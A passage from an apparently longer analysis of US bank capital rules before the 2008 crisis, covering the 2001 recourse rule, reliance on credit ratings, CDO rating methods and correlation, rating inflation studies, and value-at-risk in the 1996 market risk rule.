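Under the rule, a bank could need more capital after selling loans than if it had kept them. The OCC, Federal Reserve, FDIC and OTS gave the example of a bank that sells $100 million of credit card loans and keeps a $10 million residual. Under the old rules it needed $8 million of capital, the same as if it had never sold the loans. From 2002, it needed $10 million if the residual did not qualify. Many commenters thought this too harsh. The regulators replied that a large residual is itself a warning sign,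 because investors demand a bigger cushion when the loans are poor.

They worried more about how banks valued residuals. Many residuals had no active market, so a bank estimated their value from its own forecasts of losses, early repayments and interest rates. Under the accounting rules of the time, it could book a gain when it sold the loans, which raised its reported capital. If the forecasts were too optimistic, the added capital did not exist. Examiners had found estimates based on "unwarranted assumptions".

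Supervisors were most concerned about a type of residual called a credit-enhancing interest-only strip, a claim on the interest left over after investors are paid and expenses and losses are covered. Whatever the strips' rating, a bank could count them only up to 25% of its Tier 1 capital, and it had to hold a dollar of capital against each dollar of strips within that limit. For example, a bank with $320 of Tier 1 capital and $100 of strips deducted $20 from its capital and held $80 of capital against the remaining $80 of strips.

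In 1998 the same regulators had considered a limit on such strips and decided against it, partly because they saw benefits in banks using their own valuation tools. By 2001 they had lost much of their confidence in those tools. Yet ratings also rest on forecasts of loan losses, so the regulators were accepting for senior tranches the kind of forecast they rejected for residuals. They had reason to treat the two differently, because a small error can wipe out a residual without affecting a senior tranche. Only a large error endangers a senior tranche, but it may endanger many of them at once.

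The rule also raised some capital requirements, so it is hard to describe as simple deregulation. The OCC expected that lower requirements under the ratings-based approach would largely offset the extra capital for residuals at national banks, and that the increases would fall almost entirely on large banks. The timetable was less balanced. According to the joint press release from the Federal Reserve and the other agencies, banks could immediately apply any provision that lowered their capital requirements, but could delay the increases on existing transactions until the end of 2002.

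### Alternatives that led back to the rating agencies

In 1997 banks had complained that they knew their assets better than any outside firm did, and that buying a rating just to satisfy a capital rule was a waste of money. The regulators gave some ground for unrated positions. There were three substitutes:

- A bank could use its own internal ratings, but only for guarantees and similar support that it gave to commercial paper programs.
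- It could use a rating that an agency had given to a whole financing program, if its own position met the agency's conditions.
- It could use credit-assessment software, provided that a rating agency had developed it.

All three methods could produce a weight of 100% or 200%, but not the 50% or 20% available with an outside rating, and a bank could not use them for residuals. The bank also had to convince its supervisor that the method was sound. For internal ratings, this included having independent staff assign or review the grades and tracking how the rated positions performed over time.

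The regulators said banks would have an incentive to grade their exposures in whatever way minimised their required capital. The safeguards against this were fairly demanding.

But the substitutes were all tied to the rating agencies' judgments, so none gave supervisors an independent assessment of risk. Internal grades had to correspond to the agencies' grades, and the assumptions behind them had to be consistent with the agencies' or more conservative. The software had to produce results that matched the agencies' ratings of traded securities. A bank could be more cautious than the agencies, but if it only met the standard, it would reproduce any mistake they made about home loans.

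### The commenters' warning and the regulators' reply

Several commenters on the March 2000 proposal objected to its reliance on rating agencies. They argued that ratings were not intended to measure risk for capital requirements and might be unreliable for that purpose without market discipline. They also pointed to a conflict of interest, because regulators need an objective rating but the bank whose capital depends on it may be paying for it.

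These complaints came from a minority, but commenters generally supported the ratings-based approach. The Mercatus Center's *The Recourse Rule and Its Role in the Last Crisis* lists the large banks Citibank, Wells Fargo and Bank of America among the commenters. It also reports that groups whose banks had commented later increased their holdings of the securities the rule favoured.

The OCC, Federal Reserve, FDIC and OTS answered that investors rely on ratings when they decide what to buy, and that this reliance disciplines the rating agencies and gives their ratings credibility in the market. Because the market relied on ratings, the regulators were confident they could use them as a major factor in setting capital.

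This argument is circular because some of the market's apparent trust in ratings came from the rule itself. Once the rule was in force, a bank had to use a tranche's rating to calculate its capital, whatever it thought of the loans. The more tranches banks bought, the more the market seemed to trust ratings. This is an example of Partnoy's regulatory licence, since a bank that wants the 20% risk weight has no reason to punish an agency for generous ratings.

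The way bank regulators chose rating agencies had the same weakness. They accepted ratings from any NRSRO, so they depended on the SEC staff's recognition test, which was based on a firm's standing in the market.

The reply was only partly circular, because investors had used ratings long before 2001 and many of them had no capital requirement to reduce. The regulators' earlier remark that ratings work best for securities that would have them anyway suggests a better defence, since a rating that investors want for their own purposes is at least partly independent of the capital rule. But the final definition of a traded tranche did not require this independence. Outside investors had to be likely to rely on the rating, but they could be other banks seeking the same low risk weight.

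Even when investors genuinely rely on credit ratings, this is weak evidence that they discipline the rating agencies. Investors discipline an agency when they notice its mistakes and stop using it. Those who rely on ratings because they cannot analyse the loans themselves will mostly notice mistakes after losses occur. When a type of CDO was new, they also had very few past defaults to learn from.

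### The power to override a rating

The regulators reserved the authority to override a rating, or to stop accepting certain ratings, either case by case or through a broader supervisory policy. They could also change the risk weight of any asset if the standard weight did not reflect its risk. At the FDIC this power belonged to the director of the Division of Supervision. The OCC committed to looking at the substance of a transaction, whatever its form. Its *Risk-Based Capital* (2001), a bulletin sent to national banks a week after the rule was published, listed the power to modify a weight among the rule's main features.

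In principle, no supervisor had to accept an AAA rating on a CDO. A supervisor could have assigned a higher risk weight to one suspect tranche, or all four could have agreed on a higher risk weight for every CDO made from lower-rated mortgage tranches.

It remains unclear whether any of them used the power against a highly rated mortgage tranche before the crisis. The OCC's later account of Citibank's liquidity puts, the case where the power would have mattered most, gives no sign that it was used.

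To overrule a rating, an examiner needed an independent estimate of the risk, and the OCC's examiners had no direct knowledge of the loans behind Citigroup's CDOs. A regulator that acted alone would also have made its own banks hold more capital than competitors with the same bonds, which was the inconsistency the joint rule was meant to end. The power was therefore most useful to a supervisor that had kept up its own analysis of mortgage risk, but the rule made that analysis less necessary for everyday work.

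### The 2004 rule on conduits

Banks that sponsored conduits often did not own the conduits' assets. They promised to lend to a conduit if investors stopped buying its commercial paper, an arrangement known as a liquidity line. In 2003 a change in accounting standards brought the assets of many conduits onto their sponsors' balance sheets, which could have subjected all those assets to full capital requirements.

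The four regulators let banks leave these assets out of the risk-based calculation, at first under a temporary rule due to expire on 1 July 2004. The final rule, published by the OCC (2004) and the other three agencies, made the exclusion permanent. In exchange, it set a capital charge for short-term liquidity lines by treating a percentage of the unused commitment as if the bank had already lent it. This percentage, called the conversion factor, was 10% for eligible lines with an original maturity of one year or less and stayed at 50% for longer ones.

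Suppose a bank supports a conduit with $100 million of assets at a 100% risk weight. If the bank held the assets itself, it would need $8 million of capital. If it gave the conduit a liquidity line instead, it would need $4 million for a line of more than a year and $0.8 million for a line of a year or less. A bank could therefore cut its requirement by four-fifths by writing a 364-day line instead of a longer one and renewing it each year.

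To be eligible, a line had to pass tests of the quality of the assets it could fund. The regulators treated a line that failed as recourse or as a direct credit substitute, which carried a much higher capital charge. According to the FDIC's notice (2004), they gave banks time to adjust by counting every liquidity line for commercial paper as eligible until 30 September 2005, whether or not it met the tests.

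A low factor is reasonable if conduits rarely draw on their lines and seldom do so at the same time. Most lines do go unused in ordinary years, and the quality tests were meant to stop banks from using the lines to cover bad loans. The assumption about timing was the weak point, because if investors abandoned commercial paper generally, as they did in 2007, a bank could have to fund the whole $100 million at once. It would then need another $7.2 million of capital when capital was hardest to raise.

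## How mortgage securities were rated, and how the ratings performed

The 2001 rule set the same capital requirement for AAA mortgage securities and AAA CDO tranches. That was reasonable only if AAA meant the same thing for both, and the agencies claimed it did. In 2007, S&P called its ratings "a uniform measure of credit quality globally and across all types of debt instruments". But the agencies used different methods to rate them. They modelled the home loans behind a mortgage security, whereas for a CDO they generally took the ratings of its mortgage tranches as given and added an assumption about how often those tranches would fail together.

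### From loan data to required protection

The arranger of a mortgage security gave the rating agency data on the loans in the pool. *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom* (Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery, 2010), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes how Moody's analyzed the data. Moody's looked at each borrower's credit score, debt payments relative to income, loan size relative to the home's value, and whether the borrower had documented their income, among other things. Its model estimated how these characteristics, together with house prices and interest rates, affected losses on the loans. Moody's then simulated many possible paths for house prices and interest rates and calculated the pool's losses on each path.

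The agency used this distribution of losses to decide how much protection each grade needed. The usual measure is subordination, the share of the pool that takes losses before a given grade does. If $850 million of a $1 billion pool is rated AAA, AAA subordination is 15%.

Suppose, to simplify, that losses exceed 5% of the pool on 50 of 1,000 simulated paths and 18% on one. An agency that accepts one chance in 1,000 of a loss at AAA would require 18% subordination for that grade. If it accepts one chance in 20 at some lower grade, it would require 5%. The agency could require less subordination if the deal had other protection, such as a bond insurer's guarantee or "excess spread", the interest from borrowers that is left after the deal pays investors their interest and covers its expenses.

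On average, rating agencies gave AAA ratings to 82.4% of a subprime deal and 93.1% of an Alt-A deal. Alt-A deals contained loans to borrowers with better credit but often without full proof of income.

The agencies had to make several judgments, above all about which house-price paths were likely. Moody's model projected house-price growth from interest rates and recent growth, so projections made in 2005 started from a boom. Analysts could also adjust a rating for the quality of the lender or of the data. An internal S&P email, later published by the Senate, called the firm's approach to these securities "inherently flexible and subjective" and expressed doubt that the firm was complying with its own written criteria. The 2006 Act gave the SEC new powers, including the power to act against agencies that broke their stated procedures.

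### How correlation turned BBB tranches into AAA

A CDO's collateral was often a set of BBB mortgage tranches, and the rating agency used their ratings to estimate how likely each was to default. It also had to decide how closely their defaults were correlated. In the standard method, a computer draws a random number for each security, with the numbers correlated to the chosen degree, and counts a default whenever a number falls below a set threshold. The agency repeats this many times to estimate how often losses reach each slice of the CDO.

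Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, use two bonds to show why correlation matters. Each bond has a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing, and otherwise pays $1. An arranger pools them and issues two $1 tranches. The junior tranche fails if either bond defaults, and the senior tranche fails only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the senior tranche fails 10% × 10% = 1% of the time. If the bonds always default together, it fails 10% of the time and is no safer than either bond.

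For cases in between, write p for each bond's chance of default and ρ for the correlation between them. The chance that both default is then

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

If each bond has a 10% chance of default, a correlation of 0.1 between defaults raises the senior tranche's chance of failing from 1% to 1.9%, and a correlation of 0.2 raises it to 2.8%. An agency that assumed independence when the true correlation was 0.2 would therefore understate the risk by almost two-thirds, even if it knew each bond's chance of default exactly.

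The junior tranche fails 19% of the time. If the arranger pools it with an identical junior tranche from another pair of bonds and divides the pool into senior and junior tranches again, the new senior tranche fails only when both of the original junior tranches do. With independent defaults, that happens 19% × 19% = 3.6% of the time, so the new senior tranche is safer than the original bonds. But if the two original junior tranches always fail together, the new senior tranche also fails 19% of the time, so all of the improvement comes from assuming independence.

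The agencies assumed that correlations among mortgage tranches were low. *Collateral Damage* (Cordell, Huang and Williams, 2012), a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia study, traces this assumption to a time when it was more sensible. In 1999 and 2000, only 21% of the collateral in CDOs of this type was related to mortgages. The rest included aircraft leases and loans on manufactured homes, many of which did badly in the recession that followed. Managers moved into home loans, which had performed well, and the agencies favoured the change. By 2003, residential mortgage securities and other CDOs made up more than half of the collateral.

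The agencies then gave CDOs credit for diversification across dealers, even though the dealers' mortgage pools were much alike. The agencies gave better ratings to individual pools that spread their loans around the country, so pools from different dealers covered similar areas. The credit would have made sense if, for example, one dealer's pools had come mostly from the Northeast and another's from California. Almost all the loans in a pool were also new when the arranger securitized them, and pools from the same year shared the same lending standards. Spreading loans widely reduced the risk of a single pool, but it made different pools more likely to fail together.

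The same bonds also turned up in many CDOs. Cordell and colleagues counted 5,496 BBB subprime bonds, which appeared 36,901 times in the 727 CDOs they studied. Arrangers could reuse a bond because a CDO did not have to own it. The CDO could sell a credit default swap, a contract in which it received regular payments and agreed to compensate the buyer if the bond failed. In this way, $64 billion of BBB subprime bonds became $140 billion of CDO collateral.

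### How a small error grows

Coval and colleagues also ran a larger simulation, with 40 pools of 100 bonds each. Every bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, which corresponds to a rating just below investment grade. A bond that defaulted would pay back half its value. The correlation was 0.20 between bonds in the same pool and zero between bonds in different pools.

Each of the 40 pools had a junior tranche that absorbed losses up to 6% of the pool's value, a middle tranche that absorbed the next 6%, and a senior tranche that made up the other 88%. The middle tranche earned the lowest investment-grade rating and the senior tranche earned AAA. A second pool combined the 40 middle tranches and was divided in the same proportions. This time both the middle and senior tranches earned AAA, so 94% of the second pool was rated AAA, although every security in it had the lowest investment-grade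 rating.

The next table shows how those ratings change if the original estimates were wrong.

| True value | First-round middle | First-round senior | Second-round middle | Second-round senior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As assumed (default 5%, correlation 0.20) | BBB | AAA | AAA | AAA |
| Default probability 7.5% | B | AAA | BBB | AAA |
| Default probability 10% | CCC | A | Below the scale | AAA |
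| Default probability 12.5% | CC | BBB | Below the scale | B |
| Correlation 0.40 | BB | A | B | AAA |
| Correlation 0.60 | B | BBB | C | AAA |

At a default probability of 7.5%, the bonds would still be rated BB, but the second-round middle tranche falls from AAA to BBB. At 10%, that tranche loses half its expected payoff. The first-round senior tranche loses only 0.01% of its expected payoff at 10%, but its rating still drops to A. High grades are so close together that a tiny change in risk can move a security from one to another. Fitch's default rates for CDOs ranged only from 0.02% to 0.75% a year across the ten investment grades from AAA to BBB-.

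The second-round senior tranche looks safe in most rows of the table, partly because the simulation sets the correlation between pools to zero. Real mortgage pools depended on the same national housing market, and any positive correlation between them would make that tranche riskier than the table shows.

A CDO of mortgage tranches repackages securities that were themselves made by dividing up a pool of home loans. According to Cordell and colleagues, the average AAA subprime bond was safe until losses on its pool reached about 23%, but the BBB bonds below it were worthless once losses reached 8%. Forecasts in early 2007 typically put losses on subprime deals at 3% to 5%, so losses would have had to be roughly five to eight times the forecast to reach the AAA bonds. If the BBB bonds all failed together, a CDO made from them, including its AAA tranche, would be worthless at only about 1.5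 to 2.5 times the forecast.

Analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers warned in 2005 that new BBB mortgage bonds risked downgrades if house-price growth merely slowed to 5%.

### Standards for mortgage securities during the boom

A model can be wrong about the future even when an agency applies it consistently. To find out whether the agencies had also relaxed their standards, Ashcraft and colleagues collected data on 3,144 subprime and Alt-A deals from 2001 to 2007, nearly 90% of the total. These deals were backed by 12.1 million loans. For each half-year, they estimated a simple default model using only data from before that period, so that hindsight about the crash would not affect its predictions. They then compared the protection the agencies required with the risk the model predicted.

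For subprime deals, AAA subordination rose from 2001 to the end of 2004 and then stayed fairly flat until mid-2007. This broadly matches the agencies' own account. A Moody's executive told the Senate in 2007 that his firm had raised its loss expectations and required protection by about 30% between 2003 and 2006. But the loans became much riskier after 2004, so protection should have kept rising. Adjusted for risk, AAA subordination fell by 13 percentage points for subprime deals and 3 points for Alt-A deals between the start of 2005 and mid-2007. These declines were large relative to the whole-sample averages of 17.6% for subprime and 6.9% for Alt-A.

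Risk-adjusted protection may have declined for several reasons. About half of the decline came from slower growth in house prices, which the agencies might have ignored because they try not to adjust ratings for every change in the economy. But risk-adjusted protection also fell with house-price growth held constant. The agencies may have been slow to react because early defaults on loans from 2003 to 2005 had been low. Or they may have given in to commercial pressure, since the decline coincided with the peak of the market, when arrangers issued about 250 deals a quarter. But pressure for fees does not easily explain why standards became stricter from 2001 to 2004.

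Frank Raiter, who had run residential mortgage ratings at S&P, told the Senate in 2010 that S&P had repeatedly delayed a new model in 2004 and 2005, built on more loans and more recent defaults, and had never fully adopted it. He thought the new model would have required much more protection for the riskiest deals and might have made them unprofitable. Raiter was a former employee speaking after the crash, but his account matches the timing that Ashcraft and colleagues found in the data.

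The ratings still contained information. Deals for which the agencies required more protection generally did have more defaults. But if two deals had the same shares of AAA and investment-grade bonds, the one with a 10% higher predicted default rate had 8% to 15% more early defaults. Deals with many "low-doc" loans, where the agency had only the borrower's word about income, did even worse. The agencies could have seen both warning signs when they rated the deals.

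The agencies' main defence was that nobody had expected house prices to fall so steeply. That is a fair explanation for the scale of the losses, since the study's own model also predicted far too few defaults in the last years of the sample. But it does not explain why the agencies misjudged some deals relative to others, a pattern that appeared in deals from every year, including early ones that the crisis barely affected.

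### Adjustments to CDO ratings

Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared the ratings of 916 CDOs with the output of a leading agency's main model and found that the agency had often made the AAA tranche larger than the model implied. The average difference was 12.1% in a working-paper version.

The likely reasons for an adjustment, such as a good manager, did not explain the adjustments well. The largest adjustments went to CDOs for which the model allowed only a small AAA tranche, and those CDOs later suffered worse downgrades. If the analysts had been improving on the model by adding useful information, downgrades should not have increased with the size of the adjustment.

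Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, also compared two departments of one agency. The ratings department, which assessed new deals, made more favourable assumptions than the surveillance department, which monitored them afterwards and had different financial incentives. Under the surveillance department's methods, about one CDO in five would have had at least one AAA tranche that failed the main rating test. The difference between the departments remained when Griffin and Tang allowed for changes in the collateral between the two assessments.

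Researchers disagree about whether competition led arrangers to shop for a generous agency or led the agencies to match each other. Ashcraft and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Benmelech and Dlugosz, which examined the wave of downgrades across different kinds of CDO and found that agencies more often downgraded securities that had only one rating. Benmelech and Dlugosz took this as evidence of shopping, because the arranger had presumably kept the best offer and dropped the others. Ashcraft and colleagues found the same pattern in subprime deals, although very few deals in their sample had only one rating.

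By contrast, *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, a study of CDOs, found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P were more likely to default than those rated by only one of them. The two agencies often disagreed considerably about correlations and even about the quality of the collateral, yet they typically allowed AAA tranches of identical size, which would be unlikely if each had simply followed its model. The study suggests that both agencies adjusted their results to compete with each other. If so, the 2001 rule's requirement of two ratings for an untraded tranche was a weak safeguard, because the second rating was not independent of the first.

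These adjustments, made outside the model, made matters worse, but the model's correlation assumption was probably a bigger reason why CDOs failed. According to Cordell and colleagues, the junior AAA bonds of CDOs made from BBB tranches had average subordination of about 25%. Another 12 percentage points would not have protected them if most of the BBB tranches failed together.

### Whether investors checked the ratings

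In 2001 the bank regulators argued that investors' reliance on ratings would discipline the agencies. Preliminary results in *Credit Ratings and Security Prices in the Subprime MBS Market* (Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2011) suggest that investors gave ratings more weight than they deserved. Ratings were closely related to prices even after the study controlled for many features of the loans and securities, but the variation in ratings that those features didn't explain was much less useful for predicting defaults.

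Some buyers were more sceptical. According to the trade publication HousingWire, He, Qian and Strahan found that in the boom years investors demanded a yield spread about 10% higher on a large issuer's tranches than on similarly rated tranches from a small one. The three researchers thought the agencies had favoured their biggest customers, but they could not control for the underlying loans. If they are right, investors had spotted some of the inflated ratings and asked for compensation. A bank that bought the higher-yielding tranche earned the extra income, but the 2001 rule did not require it to hold extra capital.

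### How much principal investors lost

AAA mortgage securities performed much better than their reputation suggests. *Regulation, CDO Exposures, and Debt Guarantees through the Financial Crisis* (Miller, 2023) cites Ospina and Uhlig's finding that private-label mortgage securities performed relatively well overall, even during the crisis. Most of the losses on subprime and Alt-A securities fell on tranches rated below AAA. Moody's expected only 4% of the AAA subprime securities from 2005 to 2007 to suffer losses or missed payments.

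CDOs were a different story. Cordell and colleagues estimated eventual write-downs of $420 billion on the $641 billion of CDOs in their study, or 65%. The year of issue made a large difference:

| Year of issue | Share of original value written down |
| --- | --- |
| 1999 to 2003 | 20% to 29% |
| 2004 | 44% |
| 2007 | 84% |

Senior AAA bonds issued in 2006 and 2007 from CDOs made mostly of BBB tranches lost more than 70% on average. A bank holding $100 of them under the 2001 rule would have had $1.60 of capital against a loss of more than $70. Patrick Parkinson, a senior Federal Reserve official, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the whole concept of these CDOs "had been an abomination".

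AAA mortgage securities performed well and CDOs performed terribly because the losses fell mainly on the lower tranches, which CDOs had bought. From 2002 until the subprime market shut down, about 90% of BBB subprime bonds went into CDOs. Similarly, in the simulation, the first-round senior tranche barely loses value while much of the second round collapses.

About 71% of the $420 billion in write-downs had occurred by March 2011, and the rest was a forecast that relied heavily on market values at the time. Some of the write-downs were also transfers, not losses to the financial system as a whole. Credit default swaps made up $201 billion of the collateral, and when a bond behind a swap failed, the CDO's investors lost money to whoever had bought the protection. Neither point changes how badly the ratings performed, since an investor who loses money on an AAA bond is no better off because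 someone else gained.

### How far prices fell

Prices of AAA mortgage securities fell much further than their eventual losses seem to justify. The main public measure of these prices was the ABX, a family of indices that tracked credit default swaps on groups of 20 subprime securities. At the end of October 2009, the AAA index for deals from the second half of 2005 stood at about 80% of face value, while the AAA indices for deals from late 2006 and early 2007 stood at 34%.

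The low prices were a better guide to the later performance of BBB securities. One of the 2007 indices fell from a high of 98.35 to about 5 cents on the dollar by August 2008.

A low price can reflect expected losses, a shortage of buyers or the fear of worse to come. Coval and colleagues point out that firms under pressure sold assets at "fire sale" prices, which pulled down the prices of related assets. An investor who could hold an AAA mortgage bond for years might recover nearly everything, while a firm that had borrowed overnight to buy the same bond could fail long before then. Credit ratings were never meant to predict market prices, so a fall in an AAA mortgage bond's price does not prove that its rating was wrong. But a supervisor could learn little from an AAA rating about whether a bank could sell the bond in an emergency.

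### Whether ratings were stable enough to set capital

The 2001 rule tied a bank's capital to the current rating of each tranche, so it depended on ratings not collapsing all at once. Corporate ratings had usually changed gradually, but the agencies cut mortgage securities issued from 2005 onwards by an average of three to ten notches, depending on the year of issue. A notch is one step on the full rating scale, such as from AA to AA-. An AAA tranche that falls three notches becomes AA- and keeps its 20% risk weight, while one that falls ten notches becomes BB+ and its risk weight rises to 200%.

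CDO ratings fell even more sharply. In 2007 alone, Moody's downgraded 31% of the tranches it had rated in CDOs of asset-backed securities, and 14% of those that had started at AAA. Of 30 AAA tranches from CDOs that Merrill Lynch underwrote in 2007, agencies cut 27 to "junk", meaning below investment grade. A bank holding $1 billion of such tranches would have needed $16 million of capital before the downgrades and at least $160 million afterwards.

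If an AAA mortgage bond was steeply downgraded but eventually repaid in full, the bank holding it had to raise more capital during the crisis, when capital was expensive or unavailable, to cover a loss that never came. The ratings could therefore fail as a basis for capital requirements even where they were roughly accurate about repayment.

The capital a bank needs also depends on when losses arrive, which a credit rating does not measure. Coval and colleagues compare a senior CDO tranche with a catastrophe bond, which is issued by an insurer and pays in full unless there is a disaster such as a hurricane. The two could have the same chance of default and the same rating. But a hurricane can strike in a good year for the economy, while a senior CDO tranche fails mainly in a severe downturn, when a bank's other assets are losing money too. Even a perfectly accurate AAA rating would therefore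 not have been enough for supervisors to judge how much capital a bank needed to hold against a CDO.

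## Value-at-risk models in bank capital rules

For bonds that banks held for trading, three of the five supervisors based capital requirements partly on value-at-risk (VaR), which each bank calculated for itself. According to Institutional Investor's *Mass in Motion*, regulators began asking banks in the early 1990s how much they could lose in a day, and the banks answered with VaR. Gerald Corrigan, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, was particularly worried about the banks' swaps and other derivatives.

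Ratings also affected this part of the capital requirement, although VaR in principle gave supervisors a second assessment of mortgage securities, based on market prices instead of a rating agency's judgment.

### How a bank calculates VaR

A VaR figure needs a period and a probability. If a bank's one-day 1% VaR is $10 million, the bank estimates that it has a 1% chance of losing more than $10 million over the next day. O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk During and Before the Financial Crisis*, give a formal definition. Let F be the probability distribution of the portfolio's profit or loss over the next k days, given what the bank knows today. Then

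VaR = F⁻¹(q),

where q is the chosen probability and F⁻¹(q) is the result that the portfolio has only a probability q of falling below. That result is normally a loss, and banks usually quote it without the minus sign. People also call a 1% VaR a "99% VaR", because losses should stay within it 99% of the time.

Nobody knows F, so the bank has to estimate it. The most common method is historical simulation:

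1. The bank lists its current positions and the market factors that affect their value, such as interest rates, share prices and exchange rates. A large bank can have several thousand factors.
2. It collects the daily changes in those factors over some past period, say the last 500 trading days.
3. It applies each past day's changes to its current positions and works out what it would have gained or lost. This produces 500 hypothetical results.
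4. It sorts the results and takes the fifth worst, since five is 1% of 500.

Suppose the five worst hypothetical losses are $18 million, $15 million, $13 million, $11 million and $10 million. The bank's VaR is $10 million. The sizes of the four larger losses don't affect it, so VaR would still be $10 million if the worst loss were $180 million.

Historical simulation also reacts slowly. Suppose one day's market moves would cost the current portfolio $50 million. The five worst losses are now $50 million, $18 million, $15 million, $13 million and $11 million, so VaR rises only to $11 million. VaR reaches $50 million only after five such days, or later if the bank is slow to add new data. The banks that O'Brien and Szerszen studied updated their price histories anywhere from daily to quarterly.

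### The 1996 market risk rule

The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC brought VaR into bank capital requirements with a joint rule, published in the Federal Register as *Risk-Based Capital Standards* (1996). The rule followed an amendment to the Basel Committee's international standard, and banks had to comply from January 1998. It covered any bank whose trading assets and liabilities came to at least $1 billion or 10% of its total assets. The OTS did not join the rule or adopt the framework for thrifts.

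A bank under the rule stopped applying ordinary risk weights to its trading book. Instead, it needed capital equal to the larger of two amounts:

- its latest VaR;
- its average VaR over the previous 60 business days, multiplied by a number between 3 and 4.

It then added a charge for "specific risk", the risk that a security loses value because of factors particular to it, such as trouble at the issuer.

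This calculation used a ten-day 99% VaR. A bank could estimate it by multiplying its one-day VaR by the square root of ten, about 3.16, which is accurate if daily price changes are independent and equally volatile. For example, a steady one-day VaR of $10 million becomes $31.6 million over ten days. The bank would need $95 million of capital with a multiplier of 3 and $126 million with a multiplier of 4, before the charge for specific risk. The latest VaR affected the requirement only if it rose to more than three times the recent average.

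The Basel Committee's early drafts did not let banks use their own models. In 1995 the American regulators proposed letting banks choose between their own models and a standard formula, and the banks that expected to fall under the rule said they would use only models. The regulators then dropped the formula, except for specific risk. They agreed that a bank could measure its market risk most accurately with its own model, because it had detailed information about its positions. Supporters also argued that this would encourage banks to keep improving their models.

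Many banks wanted a multiplier of 1. GlobalCapital's *Market Risk Capital* gives the case for a larger one, which is that it provides a cushion against rare events without requiring anyone to model them. The regulators kept the minimum at 3 but conceded that banks could count correlations between different kinds of risk. Expected gains on interest-rate positions, for example, could then reduce the VaR of a bank's shareholdings. This rewarded diversification, but the correlations came from past data and might not hold in a crisis.

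Regulators also required the bank to have a risk control unit independent of its traders and an independent review at least once a year. The bank had to run regular stress tests, which estimate losses in adverse scenarios, but it chose the scenarios itself.

### How backtesting raised the multiplier

Regulators checked the models by backtesting, which compares a bank's VaR with its later trading results. Each quarter, the bank counted its exceedances over the previous 250 business days, meaning the days when its trading loss exceeded its one-day VaR. The count determined the multiplier, although the supervisor could adjust it. The OCC called the increase in the multiplier the "plus factor". The last column shows the capital for a bank with a steady one-day VaR of $10 million.

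| Exceedances in 250 days | Multiplier | Capital before specific risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 or fewer | 3.00 | $95 million |
| 5 | 3.40 | $108 million |
| 6 | 3.50 | $111 million |
| 7 | 3.65 | $115 million |
| 8 | 3.75 | $119 million |
| 9 | 3.85 | $122 million |
| 10 or more | 4.00 | $126 million |

A single year of data is a weak test of a 1% VaR model. An accurate model should produce an average of 2.5 exceedances in 250 trading days. If exceedances are independent, about one accurate model in nine will produce five or more by chance, and a model with twice the correct exceedance rate will still pass, with four or fewer, 44% of the time.

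Some commenters pointed out that the table ignored the size of the losses. A bank whose losses exceeded a $10 million VaR on four days kept the lowest multiplier whether the excess was $1 million or $500 million each day, unless its supervisor intervened. Supervisors could also excuse exceedances caused by a "regime shift", such as a sudden abnormal change in interest rates. They could reasonably use this discretion to spare a bank after a natural disaster, but it also allowed them to cancel the penalty in a financial crisis.

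A failed backtest also raised a bank's capital requirement in proportion to its existing VaR. If the model had left out a dangerous position, increasing the multiplier from 3 to 4 did not require any more capital for that position.

### Credit ratings inside the market risk rule

Under the standard method, the charge for specific risk depended on the type of debt:

| Debt in the trading book | Charge for each $100 |
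| --- | --- |
| Bonds of governments in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries | none |
| "Qualifying" debt, 6 months or less to maturity | $0.25 |
| "Qualifying" debt, over 6 months and up to 24 months | $1.00 |
| "Qualifying" debt, over 24 months | $1.60 |
| Other debt | $8.00 |

Debt from some public bodies and banks qualified automatically. Most other debt qualified if two rating agencies gave it an investment grade, or if one did and no other agency rated it below investment grade. A long-dated private-label mortgage bond that passed this test carried a charge of $1.60 per $100, whether it was rated AAA or BBB. After the 2001 rule, the BBB bond would have needed $8 of capital per $100 in the banking book. A bank could move the bond to the trading book only if it meant to trade it. Doing so saved $6.40 per $100, less whatever the bond added to the VaR charge.

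A bank could reduce the specific-risk charge further if it convinced its supervisor that its model captured this risk. In the 1996 text, the modelled charge could not fall below half of the standard one, so $100 of long-dated qualifying bonds still required at least $0.80 of capital. The regulators said they wanted a minimum because many banks were still developing their methods. The Basel Committee revised this part of its own standard the following year.

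### Why VaR missed mortgage risk

Historical simulation can only reproduce losses from events in the data. The five banks in O'Brien and Szerszen's study used one to five years of price history, about three on average, and the 1996 rule required only one year. A three-year history ending in June 2007 began in the middle of the housing boom and contained nothing like the fall in house prices that followed.

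Many mortgage securities did not even have three years of prices. A CDO tranche issued in 2006 had almost no history, so a bank had to use a substitute, such as an index of similar securities. The easiest way to judge similarity was by rating. But if the bank used the prices of other AAA securities for an AAA CDO tranche, it assumed that the tranche would behave like them. The tranche then appeared safe in the model because other AAA securities had been safe.

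The 1% threshold was also a poor fit for securities that rarely lose money but can lose a great deal. Suppose a tranche has a 0.9% chance of losing $100 million over the period and otherwise loses nothing. Its 1% VaR is zero. Suppose a bank holds two such tranches and their losses are independent. The chance that at least one fails is

1 − 0.991 × 0.991 = 1.8%,

so the VaR of the pair is $100 million, although each tranche has a VaR of zero. Adding up the VaRs of separate positions can therefore understate the risk of the whole.

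Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues had already warned about both problems in *An Academic Response to Basel II* (2001). They pointed out that two assets can have the same VaR of $1 million even if the maximum loss is $1.1 million on one and $100 million on the other. Expected shortfall, the average loss on days when losses exceed VaR, addresses this weakness, and regulators turned to it after the crisis.

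### UBS and its $50 billion of super-senior tranches

UBS, a Swiss bank, wrote off far more on these securities than most of its competitors. Switzerland belonged to the Basel Committee, whose standard the joint American rule followed, though the American rule did not determine UBS's capital. UBS explained its losses to shareholders in April 2008. According to Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs*, the bank's general counsel and internal auditors prepared the underlying report to its supervisor, with help from outside lawyers and accountants. The supervisor, the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, then conducted its own investigation and confirmed the bank's findings in *Subprime Crisis* (2008).

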